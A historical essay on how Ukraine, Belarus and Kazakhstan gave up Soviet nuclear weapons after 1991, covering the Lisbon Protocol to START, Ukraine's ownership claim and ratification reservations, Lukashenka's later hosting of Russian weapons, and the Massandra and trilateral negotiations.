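On 13 January 1992 the Russian Foreign Ministry asked other governments to regard Russia, in place of the Soviet Union, as the party to all treaties in force. In February the United States accepted this for the NPT without argument. But START was not yet in force, so on a literal reading the Russian request did not cover it.

In a speech at Princeton on 12 December 1991, Baker accepted collective decisions on nuclear use but not a new independent command. He also expected any republic seeking full independence to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, accept international inspection and control its nuclear exports. He called for "a single unified authority" over the weapons and left its precise nature to the republics. This wording did not require the authority to be Russian. By the following spring he had a narrower aim. In his memoir *The Politics of Diplomacy*, Baker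 writes that the United States had a vital interest in ensuring that only one nuclear power emerged from the Soviet Union.

According to Budjeryn, nobody in Washington seriously feared an attack by the three new states. The main worry was the NPT, whose members were to decide in 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely. Baker also feared nuclear standoffs between neighbours that were already quarrelling. But Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, initially welcomed the spread of weapons beyond Russia, because it would break up the old Soviet arsenal and strengthen the new states against Moscow.

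Russia's leaders claimed that their country was the Soviet Union's only nuclear heir. When the four foreign ministers met on 11 April 1992 to settle the future of START, Russia's Andrei Kozyrev argued that the treaty concerned only Russia. He said it was "absolutely unclear" how Ukraine could be a party to a treaty on nuclear arsenals if it was to be a nuclear-free state.

Budjeryn points out that this was not strictly correct, because START limited missiles, bombers and launchers and only estimated the warheads on them. Ukraine could therefore have had duties under START without any right to a warhead. But Kozyrev was partly right, because all these missiles and bombers carried nuclear weapons. Admitting Ukraine to the treaty as a Soviet successor would make its claim to the warheads harder to dismiss.

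### Ukraine's path to an ownership claim

On 16 July 1990, before Ukraine was independent, the Rada stated in its Declaration of State Sovereignty that Ukraine intended to become a neutral state that would not receive, manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. Ivan Drach, a leader of the opposition movement Rukh, proposed the clause. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and Rukh's politicians also had a strategic reason. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft the declaration, later explained that a nuclear force in Ukraine would always be tied to Russia's, so a nuclear Ukraine could not be fully independent. According to Budjeryn, Ukraine also tried to join the NPT that year, but Moscow prevented it.

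In September 1991, after the August coup, another Rukh leader, Vyacheslav Chornovil, introduced the idea of inheritance. He responded to Yeltsin's proposal to move all the weapons to Russia by declaring Ukraine a "rightful heir" to Soviet property, including weapons. He still wanted to eliminate the weapons, but through treaties that Ukraine would negotiate itself. In October the Rada confirmed that Ukraine would become non-nuclear.

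Budjeryn argues that the ownership claim began as a demand for equality with Russia, and not mainly as a way to obtain money and security guarantees. The timing supports her argument, since Chornovil made his statement about seven months before the Rada first demanded guarantees. But he also wrote that the weapons would be "a good incentive" for other countries to recognise Ukraine, so he saw them as leverage from the start, even if he had not yet set terms for giving them up.

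In September 1992, Kostenko and General Tolubko told a seminar in Washington that many Rada members were dissatisfied with START in its existing form, according to a Russian parliamentary report in the National Security Archive. Budjeryn lists Kostenko's conditions for ratification: recognition of Ukraine's ownership, American money for dismantlement, the return of the uranium and plutonium from the warheads, and strong security guarantees.

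On 11 December 1992 Ukraine's Foreign Ministry sent a memorandum to Western embassies in Kyiv that made the country's claim to own the weapons an official legal position. The ministry argued that the end of the Soviet Union had given Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan equal rights to become nuclear-weapon states. It said Ukraine had chosen not to use this right and had therefore not sought control of the warheads, which Article II of the NPT forbids to non-nuclear states. But it maintained that Ukraine owned all their components, including those of the tactical weapons that had already gone to Russia.

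The ministry was claiming legal title, which is separate from custody, administrative control, operational control and launch authority. A state with title to a warhead could demand payment for the uranium in it even if only another state could order its use.

Ukrainian politicians drew different conclusions from this claim. Sinovets and Budjeryn found that for Kravchuk and the Foreign Ministry, ownership meant a right to compensation and security guarantees. Kostenko thought it made Ukraine a nuclear state in law as well as in fact. He wanted to keep the SS-24s for as long as they lasted, to give Ukraine time to find other means of protecting itself.

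### How the negotiators reached a protocol

When Bartholomew visited the new states in January 1992, he proposed that only Russia's parliament ratify START and that the other three then make separate agreements with Moscow. Budjeryn's two accounts differ on who objected. In a 2014 article she names Ukraine and Kazakhstan and specifically excludes Belarus. Her 2022 article includes Belarus and cites the Belarusian minutes of the meetings with Bartholomew, so the later account is more reliable.

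The three states had leverage because they could refuse to admit inspectors. In April the State Department gave up on a treaty with Russia alone and drafted a protocol to START that would make all four states parties. Baker recalls that Kozyrev agreed to the plan on 16 April and that Kravchuk called it "very realistic" the same day.

Agreeing on the wording took another five weeks. Baker spoke to Zlenko eight times between 28 April and 4 May. Kravchuk would not commit to a date for eliminating the weapons because he thought that was for the Rada to decide. Zlenko added a reference to "territorial integrity", which Baker took to be about Crimea and removed. The Ukrainians also wanted international supervision of the dismantling, but Baker feared that this would make the international community, instead of Ukraine, responsible for getting rid of the weapons.

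On 4 May Baker read Zlenko a New York Times editorial recommending that the United States withhold political and economic support until Ukraine committed itself. Kravchuk was about to become the first leader of an independent Ukraine to visit Washington. When he arrived, Baker persuaded him to present international supervision as Ukraine's view rather than as a condition. Baker writes that this left Nazarbaev, who was asking for guarantees of his own, with "nowhere to go".

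The Ukrainians reopened several points just before the signing in Lisbon on 23 May, and Baker hung up on Zlenko. That afternoon he put Zlenko and Kozyrev in a room and told them they could not leave without an agreement. The five governments signed that evening in a six-minute ceremony. Nobody spoke, because the organisers wanted to avoid a shouting match.

### The six articles and three letters

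The US State Department's copy of the Lisbon Protocol has a preamble and six articles, followed by letters from the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, an official American commentary, explains many of the wording choices.

Under Article I, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan became "successor states" of the Soviet Union "in connection with the Treaty" and took over its START obligations. The American commentary explains that the second phrase prevented anyone from using the protocol to decide who had inherited other Soviet treaties or property. The four states took on the obligations together, so START's limits applied to their combined forces and no state had its own quota. *Pages 155-160 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023), a description of a British defence file, notes that START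 had never specified where in the Soviet Union the cuts should be made.

Article II of the Lisbon Protocol left the four successor states to decide among themselves how to carry out the reductions and share the costs. They also had to ensure that inspections worked the same way throughout their territory.

Article III redefined "the Soviet Union" in START as the four states, and its "national territory" as their combined territory. An inspector at a Ukrainian missile base would have a telephone link to the American embassy in Kyiv. The working languages remained English and Russian, so American inspection teams did not need speakers of Kazakh, Ukrainian or Belarusian.

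Article IV of the Lisbon Protocol gave Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine a place on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled questions about carrying out the START I treaty. The four states were to work out the form of their participation later.

Article V of the Lisbon Protocol required Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time" and to start taking the necessary steps immediately. It set no deadline because Ukraine insisted that it could not promise when an independent parliament would act.

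Article VI required each of the five parties to ratify START and the protocol together. The treaty would take effect only when the last of the four successor states had exchanged ratification documents with the United States. Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, could therefore hold up an arms treaty between Washington and Moscow by not voting.

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus committed to total disarmament in their letters. START would have let the four successor states keep some 6,000 strategic warheads between them, and the pledge to join the NPT "in the shortest possible time" set no date for removing any. In his letter of 7 May, Kravchuk therefore guaranteed that all nuclear weapons in Ukraine would be eliminated within START's seven-year reduction period, which would begin when the treaty came into force. Nazarbaev made the same promise on 19 May, and Stanislau Shushkevich of Belarus did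 so the next day, on condition that Russia was prepared to receive the weapons.

According to the American commentary, the three states chose letters because they refused to accept a clause that would disarm them and let Russia keep its weapons. Using letters avoided only part of this unequal treatment, since Article V already treated them differently from Russia. The letters were legally binding only if START was ratified.

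In his letter, Kravchuk also added his own reservations. He emphasised Ukraine's right to control the "non-use" of the weapons on its territory and said that Ukraine would take its security interests into account while eliminating them. The Americans held that the statement about security interests did not release him from any obligation, but a member of the Rada could easily have read it differently.

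### What the signatories left open

The protocol does not settle who owned the weapons before their elimination, or whether Ukraine was a nuclear state until it joined the NPT. Russia and Ukraine took opposite positions on these questions in statements they attached to it.

Kozyrev declared that Russia considered Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan non-nuclear states "at the moment of the signing", so in his view Ukraine had no right to possess nuclear weapons. In its note, Ukraine denied that Russia had any special status as successor. It maintained that, as an heir to the Soviet Union, it had a legitimate right to possess nuclear weapons and was giving up that right voluntarily.

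Kozyrev's view fits the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, because none of the three had tested a weapon as a state before 1967. But Ukraine had not yet joined the NPT, and the definition does not determine who owns the weapons. Ukraine could cite Article I of the Lisbon Protocol, which made it a Soviet successor on the same terms as Russia. The weakness in this argument was that Article I applied only "in connection with the Treaty" (START I), a phrase the drafters had included to prevent that kind of inference.

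The Americans relied on the preamble, in which the parties recall that the weapons will remain under "a single unified authority". In their commentary, they treated this as an acknowledgement that the three states had neither ownership nor independent control. The text does not fully support that reading, since the preamble mentions control but not ownership. They also concluded that the consent Russia needed from the other three leaders under the Minsk agreement did not amount to "control" for the purposes of the NPT. On their interpretation, Ukraine could therefore be a non-nuclear state even though Kravchuk had a veto.

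In his memoir, Baker describes the protocol as an elegant way to make Russia the legal successor to the Soviet Union and to make Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan non-nuclear states. The text he signed names all four states as successors, which shows how far the compromise had moved from its original purpose. He may have been recalling an earlier draft or describing the result he wanted.

### Ratification

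The table's dates come from a US government chronology published by the Federation of American Scientists (1995), and the votes from Budjeryn and the *Arms Control Today* article *Ukraine accedes (finally) to NPT; opens way to START reductions*.

| State | Approval of START and the protocol | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2 July 1992 | 14 February 1994 |
| United States | 1 October 1992 (Senate, 93–6) | Already a member |
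| Russia | 4 November 1992, with a condition | Already a member, in the Soviet Union's place |
| Belarus | 4 February 1993 | 22 July 1993 |
| Ukraine | 18 November 1993, with reservations; reservations withdrawn 3 February 1994 | 5 December 1994 (Rada vote of 16 November, 301–8) |

The United States and Russia used ratification to close gaps in the protocol. The US Senate specified that the three letters had the same force as the treaty. The Russian parliament refused to allow the exchange of ratification documents until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all joined the NPT. Ukraine therefore had to accept non-nuclear status before START could take effect, whereas the protocol alone would only have required it to ratify the treaty.

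Kravchuk submitted the documents to the Rada in November 1992, but the Rada postponed considering them indefinitely. When members debated them in June 1993, Dmytro Pavlychko, who chaired the foreign relations committee, said that becoming non-nuclear was Ukraine's "intention, not obligation". He wanted to carry out START's reductions but stay out of the NPT, which he thought might expire in 1995. In July the Rada adopted foreign policy principles that called Ukraine the owner of nuclear weapons "as a result of historical events". Russia took this as a declaration of nuclear status.

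On 18 November 1993, the Rada ratified START and the Lisbon Protocol "except Article V", with thirteen reservations and recommendations (Supreme Rada of Ukraine, 1993). Its resolution declared all strategic and tactical nuclear forces in Ukraine, including their warheads, to be state property, citing Ukrainian law and a 1983 Vienna convention on succession to state property that had not come into force. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Rada ignored Kravchuk's appeal to apply the treaty to all 1,240 warheads on the 176 missiles.

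The Rada agreed to eliminate 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads. START required roughly the same cuts of the whole Soviet arsenal, and the Rada applied them to Ukraine's share. The newspaper calculated that this meant eliminating 63 missiles and 520 warheads, which would have left 113 missiles and 720 warheads.

Budjeryn connects this resolution with the politicians who wanted to keep the 46 SS-24s, but the percentages do not match that plan exactly. Scrapping 63 of the older SS-19s would have removed only 378 warheads. To reach 520 while keeping all the SS-24s, Ukraine would have had to scrap 87 SS-19s or take warheads off missiles it kept. The Rada allowed for additional cuts, so Ukraine could still have kept the SS-24s, but the Rada seems to have chosen the percentages more to make a legal argument about equal treatment than to plan a particular force.

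Ukraine would dismantle the remaining weapons gradually, in return for guarantees against nuclear attack, conventional attack and economic pressure. The Rada also demanded foreign money for the dismantling and compensation for the materials in the warheads, including the tactical ones that Russia had removed in 1992. Although the Rada had approved the treaty, Ukraine would not exchange the ratification documents needed to bring it into force until other governments met these conditions.

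Russia replied a week later in a government statement, which Vorontsov (1993) sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 26 November 1993 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*. Russia accused Ukraine of repudiating all its nuclear obligations and argued that the reservations violated Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose. Russia also announced that it could no longer service the strategic weapons in Ukraine, because doing so would now breach the NPT, and raised the possibility of Security Council action.

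Russia's argument about Article V was strong. Ukraine had become a party to START by accepting a protocol whose articles formed a single bargain, and the Rada was keeping the status Article I gave Ukraine while refusing the duty in Article V. The complaint that Ukraine had repudiated everything was exaggerated, since the Rada still accepted START's inspections and a share of its reductions. The Rada withdrew its reservations in February 1994, after Kravchuk had negotiated compensation and security assurances with Washington and Moscow.

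### The NPT and great-power pressure

Budjeryn argues that Ukraine's ownership claim failed because neither of the NPT's two categories of state allowed for "nuclear ownership", meaning legal possession without operational control. Ukraine could not be a nuclear-weapon state because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off, and a non-nuclear state was not supposed to have nuclear weapons of its own. Ukraine could maintain the claim only by staying outside the treaty, where it risked being treated like North Korea or Iraq.

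Her best evidence is that other governments accepted the republics' inheritance argument for conventional weapons such as tanks but rejected it for nuclear warheads. She also shows that Ukrainian officials used the NPT's terms even when arguing against its effects. Ukraine's December 1992 memorandum cited Article II to explain why the country had not taken control of the weapons, and Kazakhstan cited the treaty's test date when it briefly claimed temporary nuclear status.

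The rival explanation is that the United States and Russia wanted only one nuclear successor state and had the power to insist on it. Much in Baker's account supports this, including the editorial he read to Zlenko days before Kravchuk's visit. Western governments had made a promise to disarm a condition of diplomatic recognition, and Ukraine needed Western money and Russian maintenance. The contrast with tanks is also less decisive than it looks, because Washington and Moscow had far stronger reasons to care about warheads and might have resisted a claim to them even without a treaty.

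The United States also interpreted the NPT flexibly when it suited American interests. It decided that a veto over nuclear use was not control, and that having missiles on one's territory was not ownership. It could probably have found a wording that allowed Ukraine to own the warheads if it had wanted to. This counts against the idea that the treaty's two categories alone defeated Ukraine's claim.

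Pressure alone explains less about the timing. The United States and Russia had been pressing Ukraine since 1991, yet after two years the Rada voted to keep most of the missiles. It changed course once they offered compensation, which Budjeryn thinks effectively recognized that Ukraine was giving up something of its own. Pressure from Washington also did not cause Ukraine's first attempt to join the NPT in 1990, although that attempt had as much to do with escaping Moscow as with any belief in the treaty.

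Budjeryn writes that the NPT and great-power pressure reinforced each other, and that without the treaty Ukraine's disarmament might have taken longer and needed more American effort. This modest claim is convincing because the treaty gave Washington and Moscow a reason for their demand that applied to every country, and it gave Kyiv a respectable status to accept in return.

Her claim that the NPT could not accommodate a non-nuclear member that owned nuclear weapons needs one qualification. When the Rada voted to join in November 1994, its accession law still described Ukraine as the owner of the weapons it was relinquishing. The other governments accepted Ukraine as a non-nuclear member anyway, because it was handing the weapons over.

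## Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the same Lisbon Protocol as Ukraine but, unlike Ukraine, did not spend the next two years arguing that they owned the warheads. Both governments wanted to keep a common defence with Russia, so they were less concerned than Kyiv that the officers guarding the missiles took orders from Moscow.

### Belarus after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl power station stood about ten kilometres from the Belarusian border, and after the accident of April 1986 the wind blew most of the radioactive cloud into Belarus. Budjeryn writes that the fallout contaminated about a fifth of the country and harmed about a fifth of the population. Several campaigners for the victims won seats in parliament in 1990. Stanislau Shushkevich, who became its speaker, had headed the nuclear physics department at the state university and entered politics through the same cause.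 In July 1990 the parliament declared that Belarus aimed to become a nuclear-free zone. Belarus and Ukraine both tried to join the NPT that summer, but Moscow refused, arguing that they would have to accept international inspections.

Chernobyl had turned many people in both Belarus and Ukraine against nuclear weapons, so it cannot explain why the two countries later behaved so differently. The makeup of their parliaments explains the difference better. Nationalists who saw Russia as an oppressor held about 10 per cent of the seats in Belarus, while the opposition in Ukraine held a quarter. The Communist majority in Minsk drew little distinction between Belarus and Russia. Even Pavel Kazlousky, the defence minister, who thought the West should offer a political deal in return for the weapons, wanted to preserve a joint defence with Moscow rather than build a Belarusian deterrent.

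The tactical weapons left Belarus in the spring of 1992, although NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* says only that they had gone by May 1993. Belarus received no special compensation for them. According to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, the acting defence minister, Petr Chaus, complained in March 1992 that he knew little about where and how Russia was destroying them. Kravchuk had just suspended Ukraine's shipments over a similar concern, but there is no sign that Belarus delayed its own.

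On 20 July 1992 Belarus and Russia signed about twenty agreements. One package placed the three missile divisions at Lida, Mozyr and Postavy, along with their bases, under Russian jurisdiction and set a two-year timetable for removing the missiles. Russia now had administrative as well as operational control of the divisions, and the troops with day-to-day custody were openly Russian. The arrangement also relieved Belarus, a small republic with an unusually heavy concentration of Soviet bases, of a large expense. Its leaders did not want to pay for a missile force they could not use.

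The Belarusian parliament voted to join the NPT on 4 February 1993, before Kazakhstan or Ukraine. Shushkevich told the members that Belarus could not use the missiles for its defence because it did not control them, and that "we have nothing to do with these weapons". Belarus could not launch the missiles, and since the July agreement it had not had custody of them either. But the Minsk agreement still entitled it to be asked before Russia used them. A year earlier, Shushkevich's deputy foreign minister had told the American envoy, Reginald Bartholomew, that Belarus wanted a part in every decision about the weapons until they left. Describing the missiles as someone else's helped Shushkevich argue for ratification.

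The foreign minister, Petr Kravchanka, argued that Belarus did not need to demand compensation or guarantees, since the international community would take care of a non-nuclear Belarus. The few opponents were some old Communists and the nationalists. The Communists wanted to keep Russian weapons in Belarus as protection and as a remnant of the Soviet Union. The nationalists mostly attacked the military agreements with Russia, which they thought violated the country's neutrality.

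Horovitz and Wachs (2024), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Belarus*, attribute the removal of the weapons equally to great-power pressure and to an effort to strengthen Belarus's independence from Moscow. Budjeryn thinks that Belarus did not need to be coerced. Her account is more convincing for the 1993 vote, because Belarus made no demands that had to be met. The United States committed a first $59 million of disarmament aid to Belarus five months after the vote, and Belarus received security assurances only in December 1994, in a *Memorandum of Security Assurances in connection with the Republic of Belarus Accession* (1994) parallel to Ukraine's.

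### The last eighteen missiles

Pressure mattered more after Alyaksandr Lukashenka won the presidency in 1994 on a promise of closer ties with Russia. In July 1995, while visiting the missile troops at Lida, he suspended the removal of the last eighteen SS-25s. He called his predecessors' decision to send the missiles away a political mistake and said the missiles should stay because Belarus and Russia would soon unite. The withdrawal schedule still had about a year to run, so the two-year timetable of 1992 had evidently already slipped.

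Lukashenka had less control over these missiles than Kravchuk had had over those in Ukraine. He had neither custody nor administrative control, and Russian troops guarded the missiles under an agreement that Belarus had signed and ratified. He could not prevent their withdrawal, but he was able to delay it because the missiles had to cross Belarusian territory and Moscow had little reason to force the issue with its closest ally. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, flew to Minsk in December 1995 to settle the matter and promised closer military cooperation. After another delay, the last missiles left in November 1996, five months after the last warheads had left Ukraine.

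### Nazarbaev's dual control

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan between 1949 and 1989, 116 of them above ground. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov led a movement against the testing, and Nursultan Nazarbaev ordered the site closed in August 1991. The Chernobyl campaigners in Ukraine and Belarus opposed the Communist establishment, but Suleimenov's movement was close to Nazarbaev, and its success did not lead to a promise that Kazakhstan would become non-nuclear.

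At a news conference with James Baker in September 1991, Nazarbaev said that Russia and Kazakhstan should decide together on any use of the weapons. In November he called this "dual control". He said Kazakhstan did not want to be a nuclear power, but would not become a "nuclear hostage" of Moscow if Russia declared itself the Soviet Union's only military heir. Budjeryn calls this a dual-key arrangement, which would normally mean that neither government could fire without the other. In the remarks she quotes, Nazarbaev does not specify whether equipment or only an agreement would have enforced it.

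A month later, the Almaty and Minsk agreements gave Nazarbaev a weaker version, a right of consent that nothing in the launch system enforced. Kravchuk had the same right and backed it up through his private arrangement with General Mikhtyuk, but Nazarbaev had no obvious commander to turn to for similar help. Most officers in Kazakhstan, especially in the missile and bomber forces, were Slavs, and Budjeryn judges that the new state could not rely on their loyalty. Many officers in Ukraine, by contrast, were willing to swear loyalty to Kyiv, partly because they had homes and families in Ukraine.

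### The "temporary nuclear state"

Nazarbaev told Baker privately in December 1991 that Kazakhstan would join the NPT, but in public he said that it would remain a nuclear state as long as Russia did. At Almaty, Ukraine and Belarus promised to join the treaty as non-nuclear states, but Kazakhstan did not. When the French foreign minister asked Nazarbaev in January 1992 in what capacity Kazakhstan would join, he replied that it would of course be as a nuclear state, because the first nuclear test there had taken place in 1949.

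His foreign ministry developed the argument in a memorandum of 9 April 1992. It argued that Kazakhstan qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because nuclear weapons had been on Kazakh soil long before the NPT's cut-off date of 1967, and because Kazakhstan was a successor to the state that had tested them there. Kazakhstan would hold the status only temporarily, since it meant to become nuclear-free eventually, but meanwhile it would "keep powerful leverages over global processes".

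This argument used the treaty more cleverly than Ukraine's ownership claim, since it relied on the NPT's own criterion for a nuclear-weapon state. But it still depended on succession, because the Soviet government had made and exploded the bombs, and other states had already accepted Russia as its successor under the NPT. The treaty also has no category of temporary nuclear-weapon state. Baker told Nazarbaev by telephone on 16 April that there was no "third way". Nazarbaev then tried to have the promise to join the NPT removed from the draft Lisbon Protocol, arguing that START and the NPT were separate treaties and should have separate protocols. Washington wanted them together because START alone would have reduced the arsenals without eliminating them.

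Budjeryn doubts that Nazarbaev wanted a working deterrent. Kazakhstan had uranium and a fuel plant but could neither enrich uranium nor build missiles. Its SS-18s came from the Pivdenmash factory in Ukraine and were aimed at the United States, whose investment Nazarbaev was trying to attract. She thinks he may have been keeping his options open or seeking better terms before a visit to Washington in May, and both explanations fit what he did next.

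On 15 May 1992 Kazakhstan signed the Tashkent Collective Security Treaty with Russia and several other former republics. The next day Nazarbaev wrote to President Bush that this alliance had changed Kazakhstan's position and that the country would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. He asked the United States to promise immediate assistance if anyone used or threatened force against Kazakhstan. He also proposed that the missiles stay where they were, under Russian control, and took an officer of the Russian General Staff to Washington to answer questions about them.

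The NPT would have allowed this, as it allowed American bombs in Europe, but the Bush administration refused because it wanted the weapons out while there was a good chance of removing them. It was also uneasy about reports that Kazakhstan had sold nuclear components to Iran. The Kazakh government denied the reports, though Nazarbaev later wrote that visitors from Iran and some Arab states had shown interest in the missiles.

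Nazarbaev settled for much less than he had asked for. He signed the disarmament letter attached to the Lisbon Protocol, and the United States offered only the assurances it gave every non-nuclear member of the NPT. The same trip, however, included an agreement with the American oil company Chevron, which planned to invest $50 billion over forty years in the Tengiz oilfield. At home, nationalists protested outside parliament. Nazarbaev told his critics that the Tashkent treaty, with Russia's nuclear umbrella, was the best guarantee Kazakhstan could have.

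Kazakhstan's parliament ratified START in July 1992 but did not vote to join the NPT until December 1993, with one member against. The government had waited to see what Ukraine could obtain, so that Kazakhstan would get the same. The United States later removed about 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Kazakh metal plant in a secret operation called Project Sapphire.

### Russian weapons return to Belarus

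Lukashenka never changed his view that sending the missiles away had been a mistake. Belarus dropped its non-nuclear status in 2022, as Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Integration With Russia Eroding Belarusian Sovereignty* recounts. That June, Vladimir Putin promised Belarus short-range Iskander missiles and said Russia would adapt Belarusian Su-25 aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. In March 2023, he said Russia would store nuclear weapons in Belarus (Arms Control Association's *Russia Links Nonstrategic Nuclear Exercises to Threats*).

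It is uncertain whether any warheads have arrived. Lukashenka said in December 2023 that the shipments were complete, and a year later that Belarus held "dozens" of warheads. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) found no conclusive public evidence by March 2026 that warheads were in Belarus. Satellite pictures show that builders have surrounded an old Soviet depot at Asipovichy with four layers of fencing and are laying a railway line into it. This work suggests serious preparations, but the railway was still unfinished more than two years after Lukashenka said the shipments were complete.

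If warheads are in Belarus, Russians almost certainly guard them. New housing near the depot is probably for the 12th Main Directorate, which ran the Object S sites in Soviet times. Belarusian crews operate the Iskander launchers and the Su-25s. In a crisis, the directorate's troops would bring the warheads, fit them to the missiles, and probably keep custody until shortly before a launch. Russian and Belarusian forces rehearsed this in May 2026, with mock deliveries of warheads to Belarusian missile units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026).

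Belarus and Russia disagree about who can order a launch. Lukashenka says that only the president of Belarus can order the use of weapons on Belarusian soil, and the secretary of his security council says that Lukashenka has his own "red button" and "nuclear briefcase". Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision for the Russian president. The two countries' December 2024 treaty leaves the procedure for weapons in Belarus to a later agreement (Jamestown Foundation's *New Security Arrangements Between Moscow and Minsk Cement Russia’s Influence (Part 2)*). Its text is vaguer than that of the 1991 Minsk agreement, which required the Belarusian leader's consent.

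The Jamestown analysis concludes that Belarus cannot block a launch. It suggests that the "red button" may be a set of codes for the locks on the warheads, but cites only a 1991 Russian newspaper article for this. If Minsk held codes that the warheads needed to work, Lukashenka would have the dual control that Nazarbaev wanted. Without them, he has something closer to Kravchuk's procedural veto, because Belarusian crews could refuse to fire. Russia could then use its own launchers.

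He has less say over the Oreshnik, a longer-range missile that went on duty in Belarus in December 2025 and can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The Moscow Times (2024) reported Putin as saying that the missiles would belong to Russia's missile forces but that Belarus could choose their targets. Targeting is part of operational control, which neither Minsk nor Kyiv had in 1992. But choosing targets gives Belarus little control if Russian crews decide whether to follow its choices. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) puts the likely base only five kilometres from the Russian border, so Belarus would have little chance to stop Russia from withdrawing the missiles.

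On 25 November 2026, Kommersant's *Лукашенко допустил вывоз из Белоруссии ракет, способных нести ядерное оружие* (2026) reported that Lukashenka did not rule out the removal of nuclear-capable missiles from Belarus as part of a peace settlement in Ukraine.

### The three republics compared

| | Ukraine | Belarus | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Troops under Ukrainian administration from 1992, most of them sworn to Ukraine | Russian troops, by agreement, from July 1992 | Mostly Slav officers whose loyalty the state could not count on |
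| Demands | Recognition as owner, compensation, security guarantees | A place in START; no payment or guarantees before the NPT vote | Dual control, temporary nuclear status, an American promise of help |
| Price | Compensation, aid and security assurances | Aid and assurances, after the vote | Standard NPT assurances in May 1992; aid and further assurances later |
| Last strategic warheads left | June 1996 | November 1996 | April 1995 |

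The size of each arsenal explains little about the differences between the three countries. Kazakhstan had about three-quarters as many strategic warheads as Ukraine but gave up its claim to nuclear status in May 1992, while Belarus, which had 81, was the last to be free of them. Public feeling does not explain the differences either, since all three countries had suffered from Soviet nuclear projects.

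The differences in their demands match their relations with Russia much more closely. Budjeryn observes that Kazakhstan made its claims to preserve a common defence with Russia, while Ukraine wanted to be Russia's equal. Kazakhstan dropped its claim once it had the Tashkent treaty. But friendship with Moscow did not always speed up disarmament. It led Belarus to hand over its missile divisions in 1992, but also to hold back the last missiles in 1995.

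Great-power pressure best explains why all three states ended up without nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan is the clearest evidence, because Nazarbaev offered an arrangement that the NPT permitted and Washington rejected it. The treaty can explain why "temporary" nuclear status failed, but not why Russian-controlled missiles were removed from an ally that was willing to host them.

Custody mattered less than the Ukrainian case alone would suggest. Lukashenka delayed the withdrawal for more than a year even though Russian troops guarded the missiles, and Kazakhstan put off its NPT vote although it did not control the officers on its bases. Ukraine's guards probably made its refusals harder to override, but Ukraine also had the strongest reasons to refuse, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of custody from that of motive.

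## The Trilateral Statement and the Budapest Memorandum

By 1993 Ukraine's government largely accepted that the strategic warheads would go to Russia, but it wanted to negotiate the terms. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, sorts its demands into four questions: what would protect Ukraine once the weapons were gone; how it would get the value of the uranium in the warheads, which could be diluted and used as fuel in power stations; who would pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers; and how, where and under what conditions all this would happen.

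### The Massandra summit

In January 1993 Russia's chief negotiator, Yuri Dubinin, offered Ukraine reactor fuel in return for all the strategic warheads. The amount of fuel would match the uranium and plutonium in the warheads, less Russia's disposal costs. In *Diplomatic Marathon* (2005), Dubinin calls this a "peace dividend" and explains that he opened with his best offer to avoid haggling. He also thought the offer would show what Kyiv wanted. If Ukraine claimed to own the warheads only to justify payment, an agreement on fuel would make the ownership dispute pointless.

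The two delegations could not agree on how many warheads the deal covered. Dubinin asked Ivan Bizhan, the Ukrainian deputy defence minister, whether Ukraine would eliminate "all or not all" of its nuclear weapons, and got no clear answer. They also disagreed about where to dismantle the warheads. Yuri Kostenko, who led the Ukrainian side, said that Ukraine had not decided, and Kyiv still hoped for a plant of its own. Dubinin did not take this seriously, because Russian weapon designers had convinced him that no competent specialist would risk taking apart another country's warheads.

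By August they seemed close to a settlement. Dubinin visited Kyiv and, by his own account, left with only the timetable unsettled. In early September Yeltsin and Kravchuk met at Massandra, in Crimea, and announced that all nuclear weapons in Ukraine would go to Russia within two years of the Rada ratifying START. Kravchuk also agreed to sell Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet to Russia for the cancellation of $2.5 billion in energy debts.

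The agreements collapsed almost at once. Kravchuk's critics in Kyiv said he had given up too much for too little, and Russia accused Ukraine of no longer agreeing to hand over "all" the weapons. Pifer writes that Anton Buteyko, Kravchuk's foreign policy adviser, reportedly deleted the word "all" from the text. Ukrainian and Russian officials dispute whether he did so during negotiations or after the two sides had initialled the text, which would have meant changing an agreed document.

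The word mattered because in late July Kravchuk had said that START did not cover the 46 SS-24 missiles and that Ukraine would keep them. If so, a promise to hand over only the warheads START covered would have left 460 of the 1,240 missile warheads in Ukraine. His claim was weak because START's lists did count the SS-24s. It was more defensible if he meant that START did not require anyone to eliminate those particular missiles.

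Dubinin still believed that Moscow and Kyiv would have reached an agreement on their own, while Ukrainian officials expected little from bilateral talks. The final settlement kept the fuel formula that the two countries had worked out, which supports his view. But Russia lacked the money to start making the fuel, and neither country had the money to destroy Ukraine's silos.

### The three-way bargain

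American diplomats first met with both sides in London in August 1993 and became much more involved after Massandra. In December the Russian prime minister complained that Ukrainian officials were telling Russia and the United States different things, so American officials flew to Kyiv with Georgiy Mamedov, a Russian deputy foreign minister. The three delegations worked through drafts in Washington on 3 and 4 January 1994.

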